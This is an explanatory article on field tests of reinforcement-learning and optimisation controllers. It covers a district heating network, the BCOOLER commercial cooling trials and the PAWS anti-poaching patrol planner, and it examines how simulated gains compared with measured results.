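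Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a gas boiler produces only heat. The factory uses the electricity or sells it to the grid. The network also has an "active" heat store, which the controller can charge or discharge, and a buffer store between the heat sources and the consumers, which has no controls of its own. The water has to reach 70 °C when the factory is in production and 55 °C when the network only heats the building.

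Electricity prices change during the day, so a good controller would run the combined units when electricity is expensive and store the heat for later. Conventional controllers follow fixed rules, such as starting a unit when the temperature falls below one threshold and stopping it above another. These rules are robust, but it is hard to write rules that balance prices, storage, wear and supply at once.

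Every three minutes, the RL controller chose a setting for each of four devices. It could turn each of the two combined units and the boiler off or run it at one of two temperature settings, and it could discharge, idle or charge the active store. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. The designers derived these options from the existing rules. This choice kept the plant stable but ruled out intermediate settings. They also blocked the controller from stopping a combined unit within three hours of starting it, because frequent starts wear the units out.

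The controller received three temperatures from each store, the current heat and electricity demand, energy prices and the state of the equipment, but no forecasts.

The reward combined the actual costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for wrong temperatures, switching units on, runs that were too short, and ending a training run early by leaving the permitted temperature range. Wrong water temperatures, for example, have no market price, so the designers had to choose how much weight to give each penalty relative to the costs. They used the performance of the existing rules as a reference for what was realistic.

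To protect the plant, its own control computer switched from RL back to the rules if the temperature in the middle of the buffer store left the range of 45–85 °C during production. RL resumed once the temperature recovered. The lower limit was 25 degrees below the production target, so the supply could be much too cold without triggering this fallback.

### A simulator within 5 to 6% of the plant

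The researchers trained the controller in a detailed physical model that included the plant's local control logic. They adjusted the model's parameters until its output resembled measurements from the real system. In a two-day check, the simulated totals differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, reports that an earlier model of the same network underestimated electricity by 13.3% and gas by 11.6% in a 24-hour test.

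The 5% and 6% errors are for total energy only. A model can get the two-day total right even if it predicts water that is too warm in the morning and too cold in the afternoon. Several calibrated parameters also ended up at the limits the researchers had set, which suggests measurement errors or something missing from the model. The group checked the earlier model with the plant running under its usual rules. An RL controller may run the plant quite differently, and this check can't show whether the model would still be accurate then.

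### Results in simulation and on the plant

| Measure | Rules, simulated (90 days) | RL, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real plant (3 days) | RL, real plant (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of the combined units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
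| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

One kelvin (K) is the same size as one degree Celsius. Longer runs are better because they mean fewer starts.

In simulation, RL cut costs by 18% and supplied slightly warmer water than the rules did. On the real plant it cost about 4% more than the rules, and its shortfall in supply temperature was three times as large. The reward totals cover different lengths of time, so daily figures are easier to compare. The rules' daily reward fell from about −20 in simulation to −32 on the plant, while RL's fell from −15 to −99.

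In simulation, too, RL did worse in some respects. Its combined units ran for only 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 under the rules. The reward allowed more wear in exchange for lower costs.

The controller behaved oddly in both settings. It never used the second combined unit, and it ran the active store constantly, frequently switching it between charging and discharging. In effect it used the store as a larger buffer, which damped temperature swings and kept the plant stable, but it did not move production to the hours with favourable prices.

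Lademann and colleagues suggest three connected reasons. The controller had no forecasts, so it could not anticipate good hours. The reward may have given too little weight to savings that arrive late. And the discount factor, the number $\gamma$ that reduces the weight of later rewards, may have been too low. Its effect is stronger than it looks when a controller acts every three minutes, because twelve hours contain 240 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, chosen here only as an example, a euro saved in twelve hours' time counts as

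$$0.99^{240} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 cents today. With 0.999 it would count as 79 cents. A controller trained with the lower value has little reason to fill a store in the afternoon for the evening.

These reasons explain the missed savings but not the reversal, since the controller behaved the same way in simulation and outperformed the old rules there. Lademann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the simulator. Its model of the active store is a plausible source of the error. Hot water sits above cooler water in the store, and three sensors can't measure exactly how much heat it holds. A policy that charges and discharges the store all day depends far more on an accurate model of it than the old rules did. Nobody has tested this explanation separately, however.

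### How much a three-day test can show

The researchers controlled the heat demand, the electricity use of other processes and the operating mode in the real runs, so both controllers faced the same scenario. They could not control the starting temperature of the heat stores. If one run began with an extra 200 kWh of heat in the stores and the network delivered 5,000 kWh over the three days, 4% of the heat would be free, which is as large as the whole cost difference between RL and the rules.

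Lademann and colleagues normalised their measures to make runs with different starting states comparable, but any correction for stored heat is limited by the same sensors. The cost result on the real plant is therefore best read as showing no sign of the 18% saving, rather than as proof that RL is more expensive.

The colder supply is harder to explain with the starting conditions. A cold start would have to leave the water 20 K below target for more than eight hours to add 2.4 K to a three-day average shortfall.

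The simulated and real columns also cover different periods. The rules cost less and were more efficient in the real test than in the simulation, so some of the apparent change comes from the conditions on those three days. Simulating the same three days from the same starting temperatures would isolate the gap between simulation and reality much better.

The group has published data that would help with this. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated and real runs of the RL controller, a model-predictive controller and a market-based controller in which devices bid to supply heat.

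### Cooling plants without a simulator

DeepMind's work on cooling began in Google's data centres. According to its *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, a system introduced in 2016 recommended settings to human operators, and its successor controlled the cooling directly. Cooling Post reported average energy savings of around 30% after a few months. Rawat does not count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

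Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the data-centre algorithm to ordinary buildings and called the result BCOOLER. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Demand at both sites varied as people came and went, which made them harder to control than a data centre, where demand is fairly steady. The controller also had to manage several chillers.

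A chiller cools water, which pumps send around the building to absorb heat. The chiller passes that heat to a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Trane's existing controller used hand-written rules to choose which machines ran and their target temperatures and flows. BCOOLER made those decisions instead by choosing 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. The machines' own controls still made the detailed adjustments.

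The reward was simple: the less energy the plant used, the higher the reward. Comfort and safety entered as constraints. Every five minutes, BCOOLER went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every rule about the settings themselves.
2. For each combination, an ensemble of ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, and they received the training data in a different order.
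3. It discarded every combination that the networks predicted would break a limit, with an extra margin where their predictions disagreed.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalising disagreement. In 5% of decisions it explored, picking at random but favouring combinations that looked promising and uncertain.
5. It sent the choice to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could change the action.

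For an upper limit $u$, a combination of settings $a$ passes the third step if

$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction of the constrained measurement and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation across the ten networks. In the fourth step, BCOOLER chooses the lowest $\mu_E(a) + \sigma_E(a)$, the same sum for energy.

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7 °C. For setting A, the networks' predictions of the maximum temperature average 6.8 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The filter adds the two and rejects A because 7.2 °C is over the limit. Settings B and C both pass. B has a predicted power use of 320 kW with a standard deviation of 40 kW, and C has 335 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW. BCOOLER adds the standard deviation here too, so it picks C at 345 kW over B at 360 kW. When it explores, it subtracts the standard deviation instead,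 which favors B and produces data about a setting for which the networks' predictions vary more.

The team retrained the networks daily with new operating data. Like Fugu in the streaming trial, BCOOLER combined learned predictions with an ordinary search over possible actions, and it needed no simulator.

A chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so anyone who turns one off has to know that the others can cope for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote a separate rule by hand for how many chillers to run and let the learned part of the controller choose everything else.

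### Why old records taught the model to ignore its own actions

The team started with almost a year of records from Trane's rule-based controller. The controller was competent, but its records were not ideal to learn from because it always did the same thing in the same conditions, and many settings never changed.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a plant's energy use $E$ depends on the cooling load $L$ and the pump speed $p$:

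$$E = 0.5L + 3p$$

The old rule always sets $p = L/10$. In every record, then,

$$E = 0.5L + 0.3L = 0.8L$$

A model that predicts $0.8L$ and ignores the pumps fits the records perfectly. At a load of 100, the rule runs the pumps at 10 and the plant uses 80. At a pump speed of 5, the plant would use 65, but the model still predicts 80, so it gives a new controller no basis for choosing between the two speeds.

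Luo and colleagues found that their early networks predicted energy use well from the load and other conditions, but that the predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all. The usual measure of accuracy, the average squared error on recorded data, did not reveal this. The Indiana house had a related problem. Its thermostat settings were mostly constant, which led the model to estimate a physically impossible effect of sunshine.

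The team used engineers' knowledge to find the fault. Cooling specialists knew, for example, that running too many chillers at a low load wastes energy. The team checked this in the records by comparing hours with similar outdoor conditions. Two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons.

The team turned a few dozen such relationships into tests. For each test, they took a real moment from the data, changed one setting and left everything else the same. They then compared the change in the model's prediction with the change the engineers expected. In one test, the chillers were set to 42 °F (5.6 °C), and the team checked how predicted energy use changed when they raised or lowered that setting by half a degree Fahrenheit. A model that ignored the setting predicted no change and failed.

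As the number of tests grew, the team averaged the errors into a single score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average over relationships of}\; \frac{|\text{predicted change} - \text{expected change}|}{\text{typical size}}$$

A lower score was better. It became the main basis for deciding whether to put a new model into operation.

Two changes then improved the models. First, the team reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs it needed. With fewer other inputs to rely on, the networks had to use the settings. The team accepted that this sometimes reduced accuracy on recorded data. Second, they dropped the old controller's records and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which contained deliberate variation. They had about ten times as much data from the old controller, but even the improved networks could not learn from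 it how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use.

Measurements every five minutes produced only about 300 new examples a day, but the facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the old controller within a few weeks.

### Constraints that managers knew but could not list

BCOOLER needed every limit in mathematical form before it could run. The team worked with Trane and the facility managers to define 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the measurements. Software can easily enforce the constraints on settings by checking each setting before sending it. The constraints on measurements apply to future values, such as the highest water temperature in the coming minutes, so the controller can only predict whether it will meet them.

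Managers could tell at once whether something was wrong in a particular situation. Listing all the wrong situations in advance was much harder, and nobody had asked them to do it before. It was probably hard partly because the old rules kept the plant within a familiar range. People have no reason to forbid a strange combination of pumps and temperatures that they have never seen in a running plant, but an optimiser searching 100,000 combinations every five minutes may well find one.

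Some limits were also complicated. One had this form:

$$t \le \min\left(h_3,\; 3 + \max\left(h_1,\; \min\left(l_1,\; l_1 + \frac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o - l_2)\right)\right)\right)$$

Here $t$ is a temperature, and the other symbols are measurements or values that the manager sets and may change. The formula describes a limit that varies with another reading, $o$. Suppose the base value falls linearly from 50 degrees to 44 as $o$ rises from 60 to 80, and the limit is 3 degrees above the base value, capped at 52. At $o = 70$ the base value is 47, so the limit is 50. At $o = 60$ the sum is 53, so the cap applies and the limit is 52.

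Constraints that made sense individually could conflict. Suppose one requires two chillers to run, another requires a flow of at least 1,000 units through each, and a third limits the total flow to 1,800. No setting satisfies all three. Because of such conflicts, BCOOLER's filters left no permitted action in some control steps. The plant then returned to the old rules, and Trane's operators had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could take over again. The team traced each conflict to the constraints responsible and asked which of them the managers really needed.

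Other constraints were consistent but too strict. The team found these by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the written constraints had allowed it. The old controller also sometimes broke the new limits. Trane and the team relaxed such limits to match what the plant already did safely.

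The team considered turning the limits into penalties in the reward, as the Darmstadt designers did, but found it very hard to get people to name the right penalty for each violation. With 24 limits, the penalty weights would also have interacted. Filtering avoids the need to set penalties, but it requires a specific number for every limit.

None of this work could have been finished before the controller ran, because each conflict or needless restriction appeared only when BCOOLER attempted an action. Each repair also required someone who knew what the limit was for.

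### Sensors that drift

A cooling plant changes while a controller is learning about it. Dirt and mineral deposits build up in a chiller's heat exchanger over months or years and reduce its efficiency, which recovers abruptly when someone cleans it. Sensors change too. All the chillers at a plant feed one common pipe, so when only one chiller is running, the sensors at its outlet and in the pipe should show nearly the same temperature. At times the readings clearly differed, and the difference changed abruptly when staff recalibrated the chiller sensors.

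BCOOLER learned to correct for some of this. In one case, the water in the common pipe could be no warmer than 45 °F (7.2 °C), but the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. A chiller set to 45 °F therefore delivered water that measured 43 °F (6.1 °C) in the pipe, wasting energy on unnecessary cooling. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F and got 45 °F in the pipe. A fixed rule that relied on the chiller's sensor would have missed this saving.

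Such a correction is risky because a technician may repair the sensor overnight. A setting of 47 °F would then produce water at about 47 °F, above the limit. Daily retraining helps only gradually when most of the data still come from before the repair.

The records also contained simpler errors. Some sensors were stuck at one value, some gave impossible readings, and some used different units from the constants in the constraints. The team worked with Trane to clean the first site's data and wrote a checklist based on that experience, which made the work at the second site much faster.

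### Savings of 9% and 13%

Each trial lasted about three months. BCOOLER and Trane's controller ran on alternate days, and exclusions and matching for weather and load made their hours comparable. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the constraints about as well as Trane's controller.

Part of the saving came from using more energy in the cooling towers to reduce the energy used by the chillers. When the towers run harder, they return colder water to the chillers, which then need less energy. The old controller used a fixed temperature for this water, while BCOOLER usually set a lower one and adjusted it to the conditions.

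The baseline was fair because Trane's staff had tuned the old controller while preparing the plants for the trial. It was probably better than the average controller in use, so savings at an untuned plant might be larger.

The reported savings are less certain because BCOOLER's developers ran and analysed the trial, Trane both supplied the baseline and helped with the new system, and Luo and colleagues give no margin of error. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near full capacity and leave little to optimise. The data from one site cover July to the start of November 2021, with a pause in August. A year in a hot climate could give a smaller percentage saving.

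Excluding only two hours after each switch may also have been too little. Khabbazi and colleagues think heat stored in a building can have effects for a few days. Comparing hours with the same cooling load should remove much of this error, since leftover heat appears as extra load.

The savings grew during the trial, which Luo and colleagues say could reflect more training data, repairs to the software or cooler autumn weather. The trial was also too short to test which of their many adjustments mattered, because each comparison would have required alternating two versions of BCOOLER until both had run in a range of conditions. The savings can therefore be attributed only to the combination of the learned predictions, the hand-written rule for chillers, the corrected constraints and constant attention from engineers.

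### What has happened to such controllers since

Rawat describes the BCOOLER work as two live experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". Trane has continued with AI control, but through BrainBox AI, a maker of such systems for buildings that it bought in January 2025. ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites* reports the results of a pilot of BrainBox AI's technology at Amazon's fulfilment sites. The 15% figure comes from a company pilot at different buildings, so it is weak evidence of whether the newer system is better than BCOOLER.

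RL controllers remain rare in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the RL studies had put a controller in a real building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* suggests that decision-makers hold back partly because they doubt that simulated savings will appear in practice and last.

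Published field tests give some reason for doubt. Khabbazi and colleagues examined 104 papers reporting 206 tests of RL or model-predictive control (MPC) and judged that 71% of the papers used designs that could give unreliable savings estimates. They removed the weaker tests in three steps. The table shows average energy savings in commercial buildings at each step, with longer tests counting for more.

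| Step | More reliable design | Less reliable design |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Measured: 17% (66 tests) | Simulated: 23% (14 tests) |
| 2. Area controlled | Whole building: 13% (26 tests) | Part of a building: 27% (40 tests) |
| 3. Length | At least seven days: 15% (24 tests) | Under seven days: 41% (4 tests) |

A simulated baseline can easily be wrong by 10–20%, about as much as a good controller saves. Researchers who tune the simulation by hand may also unintentionally make the old controller look worse. Short tests can exaggerate savings because buildings store heat. A new heating controller that lets a building cool down uses heat the old controller left in the walls, and the building is colder when the test ends. Only four commercial tests in the last comparison were that short, so the 41% is a rough figure.

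The error from testing part of a building can be larger than the saving itself. In a simulated five-day cold spell, *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* applied a new controller to a quarter of a building. Heating costs there fell by \$1.83, or 18%. But heat flowed in from the other rooms, whose costs rose by \$1.21, so the building as a whole saved 62 cents, or about 1.5%. With steady prices, the relative error is

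$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{inside}}}{\alpha_{\text{outside}}}$$

where the two $\alpha$ values measure how easily heat passes from the test room to its neighbours and to the outdoors. For a room with no outside wall, roof or floor, the denominator is zero and the entire apparent saving is false.

BCOOLER's trials meet all three of Khabbazi and colleagues' conditions, since the team measured the baseline, controlled the plants as a whole and ran each test for about three months. Its energy savings of 9% and 13% are close to the 15% average that remains for commercial buildings after all three conditions are applied. The Darmstadt test meets the first two conditions but ran four days short of the required length. Leftover heat is a particular concern in that test because the plant has thermal stores.

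Training in a simulator can work, despite the Darmstadt result. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes an RL controller trained in a fairly simple model calibrated with measurements from the real building. Over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. Mulayim and colleagues' list of earlier tests in homes includes a month-long Swiss trial of a simulator-trained controller, which reported energy savings of 26–32% without loss of comfort.

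Labour may be a bigger obstacle now than the choice of algorithm. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed mention the cost of installing and maintaining the system. One team needed 239 person-days to put MPC into a commercial building, including 79 to build and connect the model. Another estimated that its equipment would pay for itself in 13 heating months. Luo and colleagues also say they would have to reduce the engineering work at each new site before BCOOLER could spread.

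RL might help here, because a controller that learns from data needs less modelling by hand. Mulayim and colleagues ran MPC for a month in the same Indiana house as their RL controller. MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy, about as much as RL, again with a wide margin of error. They expect that setting up a new house would take about nine days of work for MPC and six for RL. Either total includes four days for installing and checking instruments. However, MPC kept the occupants comfortable and RL did not.

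## Anti-poaching patrols: planned routes and real terrain

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) plans patrols for rangers who search for poachers and their snares, which are hidden wire loops that trap animals. The rangers follow its plans on foot and have to cross whatever terrain lies between two points on the map, whereas the heating and cooling controllers sent their decisions to machines. In its first tests, PAWS planned routes across water and up slopes that the patrollers would not climb.

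Parks want help planning patrols because they have few rangers. For example, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda at one point had only 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, *AI for Social Impact*, 2020).

### Patrols as a game

PAWS grew out of work on airport security. In 2007, police in Los Angeles began using a program that decided which airport terminals to patrol and when. An attacker who learns a fixed timetable can strike when no patrol is there, so the program randomized the schedule while assigning more patrols where an attack would do more harm.

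Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. One side commits to a randomized strategy. The other side observes how often patrols visit each place, but not where they will be on a given day, and then responds. Researchers call the versions for protecting wildlife, fisheries and forests "green security games".

The first version of PAWS, from 2014, divides a park into a grid. Its output is a coverage probability for each cell, meaning the chance that a patrol protects it. The poacher then picks a cell for the snares. In cell $i$, with coverage probability $c_i$, the poacher expects to gain

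$$c_i P_i + (1 - c_i) R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the reward if no patrol comes, which depends on the number of animals, and $P_i$ is the penalty if one does.

A simple example is a park with two cells and one patrol a day. A poacher gains 3 in cell A or 1 in cell B, but nothing if a patrol covers the chosen cell that day. If the rangers always go to A, the poacher goes to B and gains 1. If they split their days equally, the poacher goes to A and gains 1.5 on average. The best plan covers A on 75% of days and B on 25%. The poacher then gains an average of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 in A and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 in B. Any other split would let the poacher average more than 0.75 in one of the cells.

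Real poachers don't calculate this exactly, so PAWS treats their choice as partly random:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\,w_1 c_i + w_2 R_i + w_3 P_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_1 c_j + w_2 R_j + w_3 P_j}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the poacher picks cell $i$, and researchers estimate the weights $w$ from data. Heavier coverage makes snares in a cell less likely but never rules them out.

The planner solves an optimisation problem that its designers wrote down in advance, so this is not reinforcement learning. But if they described the park inaccurately, the solution can go wrong in much the same way as a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator.

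### The first patrols in Uganda and Malaysia

*PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) describes two short tests of the original planner. The first lasted three days in spring 2014, in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. One suggested route ran across a body of water, so the patrollers walked along the water instead.

The second was a four-day patrol in November 2014 in a Malaysian forest that is home to tigers and elephants. The researchers worked with two conservation organisations, Panthera and Rimba. The forest has much larger changes in elevation than the Ugandan park. The planner, which used a grid of one-kilometre cells, routed the patrollers north over ground extremely difficult to cross. They headed northwest instead, where the slope was gentler.

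Fang and colleagues identified four shortcomings:

1. The planner ignored terrain.
2. It treated the value of each cell as known and fixed, although animals move and seasons change. For the Malaysian test, the researchers had estimated these values from six months of recorded sightings and filled in the cells without records from their neighbours.
3. It could not produce detailed routes for a large park, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially as the grid gets finer.
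4. It assigned coverage to separate cells without checking whether any set of walkable routes could deliver it.

The importance of terrain surprised the researchers, since earlier studies of security games had not considered it. Some of them had already seen people fail to carry out a plan, but the cause was interruptions, and fixing that problem had not alerted them to terrain. As Perrault and colleagues recount, officers checking tickets on Los Angeles trains could not keep to the schedules that a similar program gave them, because of late trains and medical emergencies. The researchers switched to a Markov decision process, which can give an officer a next step in whatever situation arises. In a 21-day comparison in 2013, officers using the new schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than those using the usual method.

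### Why an optimal plan can be impossible to walk

The fourth shortcoming is easiest to see in an example from Fang and colleagues. A small park has four cells, with the base camp in cell 1. There are three possible routes. Each starts at the base camp and protects cell 1 and one other cell. The planner asks for these coverage probabilities:

$$c_1 = 0.8,\quad c_2 = 0.2,\quad c_3 = 0.5,\quad c_4 = 0.5$$

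They add up to 2.0. One patrol protects two cells each time it goes out, so the plan seems to need exactly the effort available. But no route protects two of the outer cells at once. If $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the probabilities of taking the routes to cells 2, 3 and 4, then

$$c_2 = p_2,\quad c_3 = p_3,\quad c_4 = p_4,\quad c_1 = p_2 + p_3 + p_4 \le 1$$

The outer cells' probabilities would have to sum to 1.2, which is impossible. Over ten days, the plan includes 12 trips to the outer cells, but there are only ten patrols. It also includes only eight visits to the base camp's cell, where all ten patrols have to start.

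A walkable plan with the same proportions would cover cell 1 every day and the outer cells with probabilities of about 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42. Each outer cell would lose a sixth of its planned coverage, and the extra patrols in cell 1 would be of little use.

Rangers who receive the original plan have to skip part of it, and the planner doesn't control which part. Poachers respond to the patrols that actually take place, so the coverage that the planner calculated as optimal no longer matches what poachers see.

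### A street map for the forest

Researchers from the University of Southern California and Nanyang Technological University joined the local team on patrol in the Malaysian forest. They found several signs of people and animals along the ridges and learned how much extra effort steep climbs take. This gave them the idea for the main fix, a "street map" of walkable segments.

Most of the segments follow ridges, streams and riverbanks, which patrollers find easier than open slopes. Poachers set traps along these routes because tigers and some other mammals also use them, so the easier route is often the more useful one to patrol.

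The new version of PAWS builds the map in three steps:

1. It divides the park into squares of 50 by 50 metres and classifies each by how easily people can cross it. Squares in a lake are inaccessible, while those on a ridge or an earlier patrol track are easy.
2. It picks access points, mostly easy squares on the borders between the one-kilometre cells, and adds the base camps.
3. Within each cell, it links the access points by the paths that take the least effort.

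Poachers in the model still choose among the large cells, which keeps the game small enough to solve. From a typical base camp, a patrol can reach about 9,000 of the small squares but only 23 large cells and 194 access points.

Effort takes the place of distance on the map. On gentle slopes, PAWS starts from an old hikers' rule, to which it adds corrections:

$$\text{equivalent flat distance} = d + 8h$$

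where $d$ is the distance walked and $h$ the height climbed, both in kilometres. A kilometre with 150 metres of climbing counts as 1 + 8 × 0.15 = 2.2 km. The daily limit is the equivalent of 10 km on flat ground, so a patrol could walk 10 km on the flat but only about 4.5 km of such climbs. Slopes of 20 degrees or more have a different formula, and routes may not use slopes above 30 degrees. PAWS also adds distance for leaving the ridges and streams.

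PAWS gives each cell a range of possible values instead of a fixed one, and the range is wider where patrollers have seldom been. In the two-cell park, for example, a successful poacher's gain in B might be anywhere from 1 to 3. If it is 1, rangers should cover A on 75% of days, and if it is 3, on 50%. PAWS minimises the largest possible regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the true values. If the poacher calculates perfectly, this means covering A on 62.5% of days. The poacher then gains at most 0.375 more than under the best plan.

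The last part of the repair prevents plans like the one in the four-cell example. The street map allows about a trillion routes, too many to list. PAWS therefore first proposes coverage probabilities without considering routes, then searches for a mix of walkable routes that would produce them. If there is none, the search returns a rule that the proposal broke, such as

$$c_1 \ge c_2 + c_3 + c_4$$

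PAWS adds this rule to the problem and makes a new proposal, repeating the process until a proposal is walkable. To find good routes, it starts at the base camp and repeatedly picks the next access point at random, favouring those that add a lot of value for little extra distance. The route turns back to base when the distance limit requires it. PAWS builds many routes this way and keeps the best one. The final plan typically contains about 12 routes with a probability above 0.001.

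### Corrections from the patrollers

Other problems didn't stop patrols but made people ignore part of a route. Like the limits that facility managers had never needed to list for the cooling plants, these problems became obvious only when somebody had to follow the plan.

Access points were on the borders of cells, so some routes led up to a mountaintop, a short way down the other side to an access point, and then back uphill. This annoyed patrollers, who would naturally skip the descent. The researchers made mountaintops access points too, and PAWS now includes such a descent only where it covers an area with many animals.

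The original distance limit also didn't account for the time patrollers spend recording signs of animals and people. They record these signs only once on a ridge they walk twice in a day, so an out-and-back route takes less time than a loop of the same length. Fang and colleagues added a limit on working time.

Two further corrections to the route planner concerned effort. A path along the side of a steep hill involves no climbing but is much harder than flat ground, so the planner now counts it as longer. A ridge is worth a detour in very hilly country but hardly matters where the land is nearly level, so the preference for ridges now depends on how sharply they stand out.

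Managers can also set how often PAWS chooses unfamiliar routes. On these routes, patrollers must find water and ways around obstacles, which takes experience and equipment that not every team has. But if patrols kept to familiar routes, poachers would move elsewhere.

A walkable route must also suit the patrollers, so each suggested route comes with an elevation chart and a difficulty estimate. Some patrollers are better at long, flat walks and others at short, steep ones, and the planner can assign routes accordingly.

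### Results in Malaysia

In August 2015, unlike in the first test, patrollers mostly followed a suggested route. They said the new routes were easier because they kept to ridges. The routes PAWS recommended most strongly were close to what a human planner would have chosen. This similarity is good evidence that the routes were realistic, but it also suggests that PAWS might do more to save planners time than to improve their plans.

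Fang and colleagues compared what the patrols found with records from an earlier tiger survey in the same area:

| | All PAWS patrols | Parts in areas new to the patrollers | Earlier tiger survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (km) | 130.11 | 20.1 | 624.75 |
| Signs of human activity per km | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Signs of animals per km | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

PAWS patrols found about 50% more signs of human activity per kilometre than earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues say this is not a fair comparison because the earlier patrols had a different purpose. Those teams were surveying tigers and did not choose their routes to find poachers. Poaching may also have increased between the two sets of patrols.

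The sample was small too. PAWS patrols averaged 9.29 km a day and 4.67 days a trip, so 130 km amounts to about three trips. The result for new areas rests on only about 22 signs of human activity, such as a lighter, an old camp and markings on trees. These signs are a proxy for poaching. National Geographic (2016) reported that PAWS had not led to any arrests by June 2016.

The Malaysian patrols therefore show that the repair made routes walkable. Nobody tested the game-theoretic plan against an experienced planner's, so the patrols can't show which protects animals better.

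### Learning where the snares are

Later versions of PAWS focus on predicting where poaching will happen. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on patrol records from SMART, the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool, which rangers use in more than 800 protected areas. For each square kilometre and three-month period, the model predicts whether rangers will find signs of poaching. Its inputs include slope, forest cover, animal density, distance to roads and villages, and how much rangers patrolled there in the previous period.

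A snare in a cell proves that poachers were there, but a record with no snare is less reliable because the rangers may have missed a well-hidden wire. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, only 0.36% of records were positive, compared with 14.3% in Murchison Falls. Rangers at Srepok travel by motorbike, which makes snares easier to miss.

The model therefore treats an empty record as more reliable if rangers covered more ground in the cell. It combines several classifiers, all trained on every positive record but each on a different selection of the empty ones. One might use all the empty records, while another drops those from cells where rangers walked less than, say, 2 km.

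Xu and colleagues also changed the route planner to avoid uncertain predictions. The value of patrolling cell $v$ is

$$U_v = g_v - \beta\, g_v\, \nu_v$$

where $g_v$ is the predicted chance of finding poaching, $\nu_v$ is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the amount of caution. With $\beta = 1$, a cell with a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.15. A cell with a 25% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.225, so the planner prefers it.

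Xu and colleagues calculated that the cautious plan would increase snare detection by an average of 30%. However, they scored both the cautious and ordinary plans with the formula that the cautious plan was designed to maximise, so it was almost certain to score higher. The paper's field tests checked the predictions but did not test the routes.

### Blind tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok

Earlier tests of poaching predictions took place in Queen Elizabeth National Park. In the first, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that a model had marked as hotspots, and found three sets of snares. Perrault and colleagues say this was better than 91% of past months, but Xu and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because it had no control group. In a longer test that followed, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas with high predicted risk as in areas with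 low predicted risk.

Xu and colleagues tested the model in areas it rated high, medium or low risk, all of which rangers had seldom patrolled. They did not tell the rangers the ratings. If the model worked, rangers should find more poaching in the areas it rated riskier. The table shows the share of patrolled cells where rangers found any poaching, and the number of such cells per 10 km of patrol, calculated from the same data.

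| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk | High, per 10 km | Medium, per 10 km | Low, per 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

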